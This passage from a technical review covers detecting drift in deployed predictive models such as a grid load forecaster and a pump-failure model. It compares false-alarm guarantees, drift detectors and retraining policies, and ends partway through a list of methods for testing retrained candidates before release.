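The design also shows a common way to reduce false alarms. It sets each threshold at a level that about 5 percent of normal traffic windows exceed, and requires three alarms in a row before retraining. If windows were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries. Neighbouring windows on a real network resemble each other, so it would happen more often. The 5 percent is also uncertain, because it comes from only 30 calibration windows and so depends on the highest one or two scores.

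### Limiting false alarms over a model's lifetime

Most textbook tests assume that someone tests a fixed amount of data once. An operator who repeats such a test every morning risks another false alarm each day. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this on simulated data with no drift, using a standard confidence bound with a 10 percent error rate. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, as intended. When they checked it repeatedly as data came in, the share of runs with at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10 percent.

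Their own test allows continuous checking of the model's risk, meaning its average loss on a chosen measure of error.

1. Before release, the software uses held-out data to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's normal risk.
2. The operator chooses a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the model may get before it matters.
3. After each new outcome, the software calculates a lower bound, L_t, on the risk since release. It makes this bound wide enough to hold at every point in time at once, with high probability.
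4. The alarm goes off when L_t is greater than U + ε.

If the risk never rises by more than ε, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ, which the operator also chooses. With δ at 1 percent, 40 models that stay within this limit would be expected to produce fewer than one false alarm in total over their lifetimes. Unlike a comparison of inputs, the test also tolerates harmless shifts. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the network's performance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye.

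The guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum, and alarms based on it can be slow. Suppose the operator of the load forecaster caps daily errors at 10 percent and uses a year of them to set the baseline. If the operator allows a 0.5 percent chance that the bound is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula for such bounds, puts U 0.85 percentage points above the measured average. That margin is nearly as large as the degradation from 2.0 to 3.0 percent, even before any tolerance is added. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that get tighter when the errors vary little, as they do here.

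A long good record delays the alarm here too. When the data may keep drifting, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the load forecaster's risk is 2.0 percent for 300 days and then 3.0 percent, the average takes another 300 days to reach 2.5 percent. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. But the guarantee is then only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With δ at 1 percent and one step a day, that guaranteed minimum is 100 days.

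*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on betting. For each new outcome, the software calculates a p-value, roughly the share of past errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small. In one version of the bet, a p-value of p multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A surprising error with a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and an unremarkable one at 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

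When the p-values are evenly spread, the gambler breaks even on average, so a large stake is evidence of change. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance that a stake starting at 1 ever reaches 100 to at most 1 percent in that case. WATCH spreads the stake over several such bets, but none can multiply it by more than 1.5 per outcome, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 outcomes. For a forecaster with one score a day, that means at least 12 days, compared with an average of about 5 for the CUSUM.

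Standard versions of this method go off whenever the data stop looking like draws from a single distribution, even if the change is harmless. Seasonal changes alone could set off an alarm on a load forecaster. WATCH is designed to avoid this by giving more weight to past data that resemble current conditions. A second monitor checks only the inputs. If both monitors go off, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data for reweighting to help. If only the main monitor goes off, the likely cause is concept drift.

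In a test on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), an American dataset on health spending, Prinster and colleagues made the later records easier to predict. The model's prediction intervals became more reliable, but the standard method still raised an alarm, while their method, WATCH, did not.

These guarantees rely on assumptions that operational data may break. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that outcomes are independent. After publication, Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory by adding the condition that new data may depend on which past values occurred but not on their order. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments. But on a power grid, a large error today is more likely if yesterday's was also large, so the order does matter. An operator can't rely on the 1 percent figure without first removing that pattern from the errors.

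### How the alarms compare in experiments

Prinster and colleagues also measured how many outcomes each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. They set WATCH and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas to a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1 percent and averaged the results over 200 runs.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending (MEPS) | 116 | 537 |
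| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach. The standard betting method took almost exactly as long as WATCH, so WATCH's weighting did not cause the lead. The lead also shrank when the lifetime guarantee was replaced with an average of 20,000 outcomes between false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach then needed 111, 154 and 193 outcomes on the three datasets, compared with 102, 156 and 143 for WATCH.

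A model scored once a day takes nearly four months to produce 116 outcomes and about a year and a half to produce 537. The alarm on the load forecaster should come sooner than this if the forecaster's error jumps from 2.0 to 3.0 percent, which is two standard deviations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in the model's loss. The most harmful degradations are therefore detected soonest, while slow ones continue for much longer, causing a little damage at a time.

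*What Changed?* compared older detectors at their default settings. DDM had a false-alarm rate of 0.65 and missed 5 percent of drifts, with delays of 21 to 660 steps. Page-Hinkley also missed 5 percent and had a false-alarm rate of 0.13, with delays of 90 to 690 steps. The researchers then tried to tune the detectors to give no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM still gave false alarms at every setting they tried. Page-Hinkley gave none only at a threshold where it missed every drift in SEA, a standard set of artificial data streams. ADWIN still missed 60 percent of those drifts. The paper recommends its own monitor, which had no errors in these tests, so its results for the other detectors deserve some caution.

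*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranked detectors over a range of datasets and found that DDM and Page-Hinkley were good at limiting false alarms but slow. ADWIN was among the fastest and found the largest share of true drifts, but it gave more false alarms. The paper discussed above also found that Page-Hinkley was slow and raised few alarms, but it found that DDM gave many false alarms.

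The rankings probably disagree because the datasets and settings differ, and that difference matters more to an operator than either ranking. A utility can't choose a detector from a published ranking and expect it to perform the same way on its own data. It would have to test each candidate rule on its own model's past errors, including some from periods when it knows the model was working properly and some from periods when it knows the model was not, though few utilities will have many examples of the second kind.

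Another limit of this research, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, is that researchers judge detectors by their delay and false alarms, not by whether the response to the alarm helped. A detector that quickly flags a harmless shift can score well in a benchmark and still cause pointless retraining. In *What Changed?*, every detector that tracked errors went off when only the inputs had changed, even after tuning.

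### What practitioners told NIST

Every rule described above needs a baseline and a threshold. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that practitioners have little agreed guidance on how to set them.

The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025. Participants included about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The centre also reviewed published work, expanding its initial set of 23 papers to 87, partly by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

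Rao and colleagues separate "gaps", which are neglected areas, from "barriers", which are known obstacles. They class performance baselines and thresholds as a gap. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. The lack of good ground truth is a barrier. The literature they cite describes ground truth as often late, expensive or impossible to get, and recommends methods that need less of it. Detecting degradation and drift is another barrier, and one participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. The cost of tracking performance over long periods is a third barrier.

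Participants also said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, the notice that accompanied the publication in March 2026, lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

The report shows what practitioners find difficult, but it gives no false-alarm rates or detection delays, so it can't show how often alarms fail. It also focuses on generative AI, although it says that its concepts apply to other kinds of machine learning. A load forecaster is easier to monitor than a chatbot in one important way, because every forecast can be compared with the measured load. The problem of setting alert thresholds applies more directly to load forecasters. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often set alert rules by personal judgement, such as a 10 percent change in the share of premium customers, and record them only in chat messages or private notes.

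### With fast, slow and no ground truth

Harmful degradation in the load forecaster largely does show up in time. A CUSUM would take about five days to detect a jump to a 3.0 percent error. The larger errors cost money in the meantime, but spare capacity should normally cover them.

The premise is weaker for degradation that affects only certain hours, and it fails for faults that do their harm within a day. When Australian wind and solar forecasts were zeroed in August 2025, an alarm based on daily errors would not have gone off until the next morning. Only an immediate check on the forecasts themselves, such as a rule against long runs of zeros during daylight, could have caught the fault in time.

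The utility learns that the pump model missed a failure as soon as the pump breaks down, but it has to wait the full six months to learn that an unflagged pump was healthy. It could therefore set an alarm on breakdowns alone. The working model in the earlier example missed about two failures every six months, so the utility might investigate after five.

If the model becomes useless, unflagged pumps fail at a rate of about 9.4 every six months, and the fifth failure comes after about three months on average. If the model only degrades to catching half of all failures instead of 80 percent, the chance of five unflagged failures within six months is about 56 percent. In both cases, the degradation shows up through breakdowns that the model was supposed to prevent, which is too late for the pumps that failed but may be in time for the rest.

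When no ground truth is available, the operator can monitor only the model's inputs and predictions. These can reveal a broken sensor or a new kind of pump, but not a change in what the same readings mean. If the monitor raises no alarm, the inputs look familiar, but the model's predictions may still be wrong.

The operator can improve on this by paying inspectors to check some cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true answers with many guessed by a second model in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose the guesses put the pump model's error rate at 10 percent across 1,000 past cases. Inspectors then examine 50 more cases, for which the guesses imply an error rate of 12 percent but the true rate is 18 percent. The guesses are therefore about 6 points too low, and correcting for this raises the estimate from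 10 to 16 percent.

Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues report faster detection than existing methods in several tasks, including recovering a distorted signal in telecommunications. They also explain that methods that use no true answers are hard to trust because their guarantees depend on assumptions about the model that an operator can't easily check.

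However, the true answers have to come from the same population as the guesses. A water utility's existing records don't meet this condition, because the utility sees failures only among the pumps that nobody flagged. It would have to inspect randomly chosen pumps, including some that the model classifies as healthy, for as long as the model is in service.

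## Deciding whether to retrain

When a drift alarm goes off on the load forecaster, the engineer knows only that recent errors are higher than chance would normally produce. Retraining would fix some of the possible causes and make others worse. It also costs money and takes the time of the people who test and approve the new model, so the engineer should find the cause before anyone retrains the model.

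Many software pipelines can retrain a model as soon as a drift alarm goes off. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a teaching chapter on secure AI systems, warns that monitoring is useless without a plan for reacting. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes one such plan. Its software retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, enough true outcomes have arrived since the drift began, and the model in service has measurably lost accuracy. If the detector has signalled drift but either other condition is unmet, the software keeps the current model, notifies a person and monitors more closely.

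### From alarm to diagnosis

Suppose the load forecaster's error has been about 3 percent for a week instead of the usual 2. The engineer should rule out a fault first. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that staff learn to check a model's output against alternative sensors, such as temperature or voltage readings, or against their own senses. On a power grid, the metered load should roughly equal generation plus imports, minus exports and losses. If it doesn't, the metering is probably at fault. The engineer should also ask whether a vendor has recently updated any software that supplies the model's inputs.

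Software can do some of this checking. The system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* flags an input if its average or spread moves more than three standard deviations from its history, if too many values are missing, or if it sticks at one value. In one test, the researchers replaced readings with random values, and these checks caught 99.9 percent of the corrupted data. The checks caught only 0.5 percent when the researchers designed subtler corruption to evade them. Passing such checks is therefore weak evidence that the data are sound.

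If the data are sound, the engineer has to judge whether the change will last. Suppose each extra percentage point of error costs $5,000 a day and retraining costs $20,000, including tests and approval. If the error is one point too high, waiting four days costs as much as retraining. Waiting makes sense if the cause is a heatwave that will end within four days, but retraining makes more sense if the cause is a new data centre that will be there for years. The engineer may be able to find out which it is by phoning the customer.

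Even a lasting change may not require retraining. Recalibration adjusts a model's output without changing its parameters. If the new data centre draws a steady 150 megawatts, the operator can estimate that figure from a few days of data and add it to every forecast. Recalibration could also correct the pump model in the earlier example, in which the share of pumps about to fail doubled. The model's 25 percent risk for a strongly vibrating pump means odds of 1 to 3, and doubling them to 2 to 3 gives the correct 40 percent. This works because failing pumps vibrate just as they did before. If they began to fail in a new way, with little vibration, no adjustment to the output would help. Simple corrections can also backfire, as EDF's researchers found when they treated every lockdown day as a Saturday, so the operator should test a recalibration too.

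Retraining requires enough sound data from after the change. The gated policy in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* waits until true outcomes have arrived for 70 percent of a training window that begins when the drift starts. At the default settings, the wait is about 2,690 observations, or 16 weeks of hourly loads. The researchers chose those settings for other kinds of data, but a grid operator would face a similar problem, since four weeks of March data contain no examples of the data centre's summer load. Waiting for ideal data may also reduce accuracy. The gated policy often trained on fewer examples than the policies it was compared with, and the paper partly attributes its poor accuracy on one dataset to this.

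*The Challenger* (2025), which deals with new data sources, treats this as a recurring choice between switching to the new model, discarding it, and collecting more data. It estimates the benefit of waiting from learning curves, which show how performance improves with more training data. The pump model may never have enough recorded failures for such a curve.

On the first day, the operator should decide whether to restrict the model's use, without waiting for a full diagnosis. It might hold more generating capacity in reserve, or stop relying on the forecast for the hours when the forecast is least accurate.

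### Schedules, alarms and measured losses

Retraining on a fixed schedule did best in the broadest of these experiments, even though it takes no account of what has happened to the model. Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations for *When to Retrain*, using artificial data, network traffic and consumer loans. Each simulation allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the artificial data, drift began halfway through a stream of 10,000 observations. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after that point for models that were not updated between retrainings.

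| Trigger | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The error threshold did badly because random noise kept triggering it, which used up between two thirds and three quarters of its allowed retrainings before the drift began. ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer errors, retrained too rarely, using only 30 percent of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. The schedule lost only when conditions switched back and forth every 1,000 observations, and that difference was not statistically significant.

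Much of the schedule's lead therefore comes from the cap on retrainings, since an operator who could always retrain again would not run out. But people's time can impose the same kind of cap. A committee that can review six candidates a year should not use five of those reviews on retrainings triggered by noise. Dasari also assumes that the true answer arrives immediately, which is roughly right for the load forecaster and wrong for the pump model. When the models updated themselves after every observation, none of the triggers made a practical difference, but those models were linear, and the result may not hold for more complex ones.

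A retraining schedule needn't be frequent. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model on daily sales at Walmart and weekly sales from 46 other retailers, with updates ranging from continuous to none. Less frequent retraining maintained accuracy and used less computing. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) found that retraining weekly or monthly changed revenue only marginally for bids in Germany's electricity reserve market. It did not test daily retraining, which would have needed about 30 times the resources of monthly retraining. Neither study shows what would happen after a sudden change in demand.

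The case for alarms is that they avoid unnecessary retraining and, if they compare only inputs, work without ground truth. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, tested this on models that predict failures in data centres, which makes their study the closest to the pump example. They used a year of hard-drive records from the storage company Backblaze, two months of computing jobs at Alibaba and 29 days of jobs at Google. In the Backblaze data, 0.05 percent of records preceded a failure. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the first half of each dataset. On the second half, they compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by three versions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs, and measured the electricity each approach used.

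On each dataset, at least one version of the test matched the accuracy of scheduled retraining and used less energy, about 40 percent less for Alibaba and under 10 percent less for the other two datasets. But no version was best on all three. The version that used every input missed the drift in the Alibaba data and left the model at least 4 percentage points less accurate than the other versions did. Those two versions raised alarms so often on the Google data that they used more energy than daily retraining. An operator would have to find out which version suits its own data, which requires the ground truth that the alarm was meant to replace.

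The energy saved was also tiny. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues extrapolate a saving for Alibaba of about a million joules a year, which is less than a third of a kilowatt-hour and worth a few cents. Larger models would use more energy, but for a utility's small predictive models, saving staff time is a far better reason to avoid retraining than saving electricity.

Retraining after a measured loss of performance responds directly to what matters. On one stream with artificial drift, the gated policy in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* retrained 60 times across 30 runs before the drift began, compared with 510 times for a policy that retrained at every alarm. Fewer retrainings often didn't produce a better overall result, however. The study used 13 data streams, eight of them real, and treated each retraining as equivalent to a set number of wrong predictions. When that number was one or less,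 the best policy on every stream was one that retrained freely. On four streams, the gated policy beat retraining on schedule, retraining at every alarm and never retraining, but only when the number fell within a certain range. The lower limit of the range was between 41 and 237 wrong predictions per retraining, and the upper limit was between about 960 and 2,000. Below the range, it was better to retrain freely, and above it, to leave the model alone.

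A measured loss of accuracy also doesn't show that a new model would do better. If the load has become harder for any model to predict, retraining will not restore the old accuracy.

### A cost rule

According to *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), retraining on a calendar schedule is "rarely a decision rule". Retraining too early wastes computing, validation and governance effort, and waiting too long leaves outdated predictions in use. A simple formula balances the two.

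Suppose that after each retraining, the error grows by a percentage points a day, each point costs c dollars a day, and a retraining costs R dollars. If the operator retrains every T days, the extra error rises steadily from zero to aT, so it averages aT/2. The average cost per day is

R/T + caT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their product doesn't depend on T, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

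T = √(2R/(ca))

With R = $20,000, c = $5,000 and a = 0.01, the best interval is √800, or about 28 days. The formula has the same form as the one shops use to decide how much stock to order at a time.

| Retrain every | Retraining, per day | Extra error, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $2,857 | $175 | $3,032 |
| 14 days | $1,429 | $350 | $1,779 |
| 28 days | $714 | $700 | $1,414 |
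| 56 days | $357 | $1,400 | $1,757 |
| 365 days | $55 | $9,125 | $9,180 |

Doubling or halving the best interval adds only about 25 percent to the total. This helps because nobody knows precisely the rate *a* at which the model worsens, and an estimate of *a* that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. The operator still needs some estimate, but if engineers adjust a load forecaster every month, the operator can't directly observe how fast it would worsen without those adjustments. To measure this, the operator could keep an old version running in the background and score it each day.

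The assumption of steady growth is the one that most obviously fails. If a data centre adds a full point of error overnight, the operator should not wait until day 28 to retrain. It should retrain if the expected reduction in error, in points, multiplied by c and by the number of days the reduction will last, exceeds R. In this example, the reduction only has to last more than four days.

A forecast error that costs little on a mild night can be very expensive on the coldest day of winter, as it is for Santee Cooper. A utility in the American South might therefore retrain its model before winter even if the average error hardly justifies it.

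The cost of each retraining, R, should include the risk of releasing a bad model. If one retraining in 50 leads to a fault that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 per retraining. Adding this raises R from $20,000 to $30,000 and lengthens the best interval between retrainings to about 35 days.

The formula also assumes that a new model enters service the moment its training data end. If testing and approval take three weeks, the model is already three weeks out of date on its first day. In the example, this delay adds $1,050 a day, nearly three quarters of the minimum total cost, but does not change the best interval between retrainings. Slow approval also holds up later retrainings. In Dasari's simulations, a retraining could not start while another was under way, so when one was due every 500 steps and the delay was 520 steps, every other retraining was skipped.

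*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested software that retrained after an alarm only if the expected gain exceeded a penalty for retraining, measured in wrong predictions. This rule beat the gated policy on 10 of the 13 streams when the penalty was at most ten. When the penalty was raised to 1,000, the software almost stopped retraining on two streams, and its accuracy on them fell to 43 and 25 percent. The rule had used the average gap between alarms to estimate how long each gain would last, and that estimate was too short.

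### Letting software learn the rule

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* describes DARE, software that learns from experience when to retrain a model. After every 200 cases, DARE decides whether to update the model or wait, based on recent drift and performance. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which action works best in which circumstances. Better predictions increase its reward, and each update incurs a penalty.

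In the main test, the model had to predict which of 120,000 US flights arrived more than 15 minutes late. About 17.5 percent did. The test compared DARE with never updating, updating after every tenth batch, and updating when drift stayed above a threshold for three batches in a row. It also included a fixed schedule with about as many updates as DARE, to check whether any advantage came simply from updating less often.

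The study scored the policies by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of late flights caught. DARE scored 0.21 and updated in 1.6 percent of batches. Updating every tenth batch scored 0.17, and the threshold, which updated in 11 percent of batches, scored 0.15. The study reports that DARE also beat the matched schedule. DARE's score did not fall when true outcomes arrived up to ten batches late.

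These results provide little evidence about a useful model. Predicting that every flight will be late would score about 0.30, well above DARE. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50, was 0.506 for DARE and 0.509 for updating every tenth batch. The study lists zero for never updating, but even a constant guess would score higher, so that comparison is unusable. DARE spent 88 percent less time on updates than the ten-batch schedule, but this saved only about two seconds over the whole run. The test also replayed old data, without the delays of a live system.

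In another experiment, the researchers rewarded DARE for accuracy instead of F1. It made 169 updates instead of 8, and its F1 score fell. Whoever chooses the reward therefore largely sets the retraining policy, and an approver who sees only the finished candidates would have no part in that choice.

### Requests from people

Unlike an alarm, a person can ask for retraining before any error appears. For example, a utility knows when a data centre will connect, and a technician knows when a flow meter will be recalibrated. Afdideh and colleagues list both changes in the systems that feed a model and manual decisions among the usual triggers for retraining. But people forget to ask, and the technician may not know that a model uses the meter. The comparisons above leave out human requests, so there is no measurement of how often they come in time.

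The utility should probably retrain the load forecaster on a schedule close to the cost rule's interval, and let alarms and human requests bring the date forward after a diagnosis. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with alarms but did not test the combination. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes a similar practice, in which organisations retrain fully every month or year and make small updates when something is urgent. A monthly schedule would make no sense for the pump model, since a month adds at most one or two failures. The utility should review that model when enough new outcomes have accumulated, or when it buys a new type of pump.

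### How retraining can do harm

A retrained model can perform worse on rare events than the model it replaces. In neural networks, new training can overwrite older patterns, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model trained from scratch can also handle rare events poorly if the operator has discarded old data. If a severe freeze occurs in one winter out of ten, a training set that covers a single winter has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and one that covers ten winters still has about a one-in-three chance. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend training only on recent data, because it used up to 25 percent less energy and hardly affected accuracy. But an overall accuracy score can hide failures on a few extreme days. For critical infrastructure, it is safer to keep a permanent set of rare events, hold some back for testing, and include the rest in every training run.

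An abnormal period can distort the new model even if every reading is correct, as the 2020 lockdown distorted year-ahead load forecasts. The operator can label such a period in the data and exclude it, give it less weight, or add an input that explains it. If the operator needs a model for the abnormal period itself, it should set a date for that model to expire or be reviewed.

The load forecaster can learn from the effects of its own predictions, just as the pump model does when overhauled pumps are recorded as healthy. Suppose it predicts 10,000 megawatts for a winter evening, and the operator responds by paying factories to use 300 megawatts less. The meters then show 9,700. A model trained on that figure learns to underestimate demand on such evenings, and its next forecast may be too low to prompt the same response. As with the overhauls, the safeguard is to record every intervention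 and correct the training data for it. In this case the operator would add back the 300 megawatts, though the size of the reduction is itself an estimate.

Training data may also contain errors or, at worst, manipulated readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that manipulated data can lead to wrong outputs or bypass safety measures. The best experimental evidence is less alarming, at least for accidental errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* added subtle corruption to a stream of flight data and predicted that retraining on the corrupted data would do serious damage. The policy that retrained at every alarm still got about 61 percent of predictions right, almost as many as on the clean data. Never retraining got 54 percent right, and the gated policy, which could withdraw a bad model, got 56 percent. The flight data were drifting anyway, and the benefit of keeping up with the drift outweighed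 the harm from the corruption.

That result gives little reassurance about deliberate manipulation, which could target a few important cases and barely change the average. The operator should restrict and log access to the training data, keep the original readings, and compare them with readings from independent sensors. It should also set aside data that fail a check until someone has explained the failure. Because subtle changes can pass all these checks, the operator also needs a trusted set of test data that the retraining process can't alter.

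## Testing a retrained model before release

The second premise in the case for human approval is that retraining and testing produce a model known to be better than the one in service. A few weeks of tests can usually establish that a large improvement in the load forecaster is real, but the evidence may never be good enough to show that a retrained pump model is better.

Operators can start with cheap, harmless tests and move on to more realistic, riskier ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment set up for testing, and moving a model into production for further tests only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Naveed and colleagues point out that no one can test a machine-learning system in every possible situation before deployment, so monitoring has to continue after release.

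### Tests on past data

The engineer first scores the candidate on data held out of its training. For a load forecaster, the held-out data should cover the most recent weeks, and the training data should end before those weeks begin. Choosing test hours at random would overstate the candidate's accuracy, because the load at 3 p.m. is close to the loads at 2 and 4 p.m., which would probably be in the training data. The test should also use the weather forecasts that were available when each load forecast would have been made, since using the actual weather would make both the candidate and the current model look more accurate than they are in service.

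Both models should forecast the same days, so an unusual day affects both scores. Suppose the difference between their daily errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Over 28 independent days, the 95 percent interval for the average difference extends about 0.2 points either way. That is precise enough to confirm a fall in error from 3.0 to 2.2 percent, but not to detect a rise of 0.1 points.

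Recent weeks rarely include extreme conditions, so the engineer also needs to test the model on the permanent set of rare events. A test on three days from a severe freeze can expose a gross failure, such as forecasts that are 10 percent too low, but it can't show which of two reasonably good models is better. Readings from old events may also need adjusting. If the freeze came before the new data centre, the engineer has to add an estimate of the data centre's load to the old readings.

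For the pump model, the engineer has to rely on older records, which contain few failures. If the retrained model catches eight out of ten failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent.

### Simulation and hardware in the loop

Tests on past data measure accuracy, but they don't show what happens when other equipment acts on the model's output. The operator needs a simulation of the plant or grid to test that. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to the simulation, and the controller operates as if it were running actual pumps and valves.

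CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest starting with rough simulations, which engineers can repeat quickly, and adding real hardware as the system matures. These tests can reveal that the candidate responds too slowly or uses the wrong units, and can show what the controller does with an absurd value. Such a test might have caught the faulty software update that zeroed the forecasts for 34 Australian wind and solar plants. An operator that buys its model can ask the vendor what it tested, including which operating system versions and communication protocols.

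The engineers' knowledge of the plant limits how accurate a simulation can be. If they built it from the same years of data used to train the candidate model, the simulation and the model may both be wrong about conditions missing from that data.

### Shadow mode and limited release

Running the candidate in shadow mode, while the old model stays in control, reveals problems that don't show up in cleaned historical data, such as late readings or a weather feed that sometimes fails. It also allows a fair comparison of the two models' load forecasts on most days, because a forecast usually has little effect on how much electricity people use.

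The comparison is misleading when the forecast affects the load. Suppose the old model predicts an evening peak of 10,300 megawatts, and the operator pays factories to use 300 megawatts less. The meters then show 10,000. The candidate had predicted 10,000, so it gets a perfect score, while the old model appears 3 percent too high. But if the operator had been using the candidate, it would not have paid the factories, and the load would have been 300 megawatts above the forecast. As with training data, the engineer has to add the reduction back to the metered load before scoring either model.

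For the pump model, shadow mode can show that the candidate catches failures the old model misses, but not that it still catches the failures the old model catches. When only the candidate flags a pump, the crew leaves the pump alone, and the utility can see whether it fails. When only the old model flags a pump, the crew overhauls it, so nobody learns whether the candidate would have missed a failure. Medicine has a similar problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that the true answers for a cancer blood test may be impossible to measure because the test's results change what patients and doctors do.

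Shadow mode is least informative for models that control equipment. If the candidate would have opened a valve wider, the next pressure reading still reflects the old model's setting. The test therefore doesn't reveal when a series of slightly wrong settings would have added up to a serious fault in live use.

A website can avoid this problem by showing one version to half its visitors and another to the rest. This is often impossible with a physical process, because two models can't set the same valve at once, and a grid can follow only one power plant schedule at a time. The operator could alternate the models each week, but the weather would differ, and each model would start with the reservoir levels or battery charge that the other had left.

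Dividing the water utility's 200 pumps between the two models would produce too few failures for a reliable comparison. With five failures expected in each half over six months, a model that catches 80 percent of them would leave an average of one breakdown, and a model that catches 50 percent would leave 2.5. The worse model would match or beat the better one in about 30 percent of such trials.

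The remaining option is limited release, in which the candidate affects operations but can do only limited damage. A grid operator might use the new forecast in a single zone, or let it differ from the old forecast by at most 2 percent. This tests how people and equipment respond to the candidate's outputs. However, the 2 percent cap would block the candidate's correct forecasts on days when the old model is badly wrong. A release in a mild month also reveals little about how the candidate will perform in winter.

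### Comparing candidates fairly

The way engineers build a candidate can also distort its comparison with the model in service, as Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show in their study of network-attack detectors. To make the comparison fair, they propose giving each candidate its own preprocessing and as many training examples as the model in service had.

In the team's original design, every retrained detector had to use the preprocessing fitted to the first detector's training data. This preprocessing rescaled each input by its average and spread in that data, then compressed the inputs into eight numbers. Each retrained detector also had only 512 training examples of normal traffic and 512 of attacks, whereas the first detector had 2,000 of each.

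The team tested the effect of both handicaps on its three datasets: CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Some tests gradually shifted the traffic from an older mix to a newer one, and others kept the mix the same. The table shows how many percentage points of balanced accuracy the operator would gain or lose by releasing every candidate instead of never updating. Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic correctly passed, so guessing scores 50 percent. Each set of runs used different random samples, so comparisons are fairest within a set.

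| Set | Traffic | Preprocessing | Examples per class | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drifting | First model's | 512 | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| A | Drifting | Candidate's own | 512 | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| B | Unchanged | Candidate's own | 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| B | Unchanged | Candidate's own | 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| C | Drifting | Candidate's own | 512 | +6.57 | +2.23 | +0.68 |
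| C | Drifting | Candidate's own | 2,000 | +7.10 | +3.90 | +1.06 |

The second row shows that the shared preprocessing caused the average loss on ToN-IoT, although the first row alone would suggest that retraining was harmful. When the traffic was unchanged, candidates trained on less data than the model they replaced performed worse than it did, and training them on an equal amount removed nearly all of that loss. This is expected, since a candidate trained on the same amount of the same kind of traffic is almost a copy of the original.

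After finding identical records in the training and test data, the team repeated the experiment as set C, with no record used for both. Larger training sets still gave better results on all three datasets, but the advantage on ToN-IoT was 0.38 points, compared with 1.00 in an earlier set of runs. Most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, and the share of attacks caught hardly changed. Even so, the detectors wrongly flagged more than a quarter of normal traffic on two of the datasets, which would be far too much for real use.

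The study also compared nine rules for updating the detector:

- Release every candidate.
- Test both models on 32 labelled records, and release the candidate if it does at least as well.
- Run the same test, but reject ties.
- Estimate each model's accuracy from its own confidence scores, using either of two published methods (ATC and DoC).
- Combine several models in an ensemble.
- Retrain on an equal mix of replayed and new data.
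- Retrain and release when an error-tracking detector, either DDM or ADWIN, signals drift.

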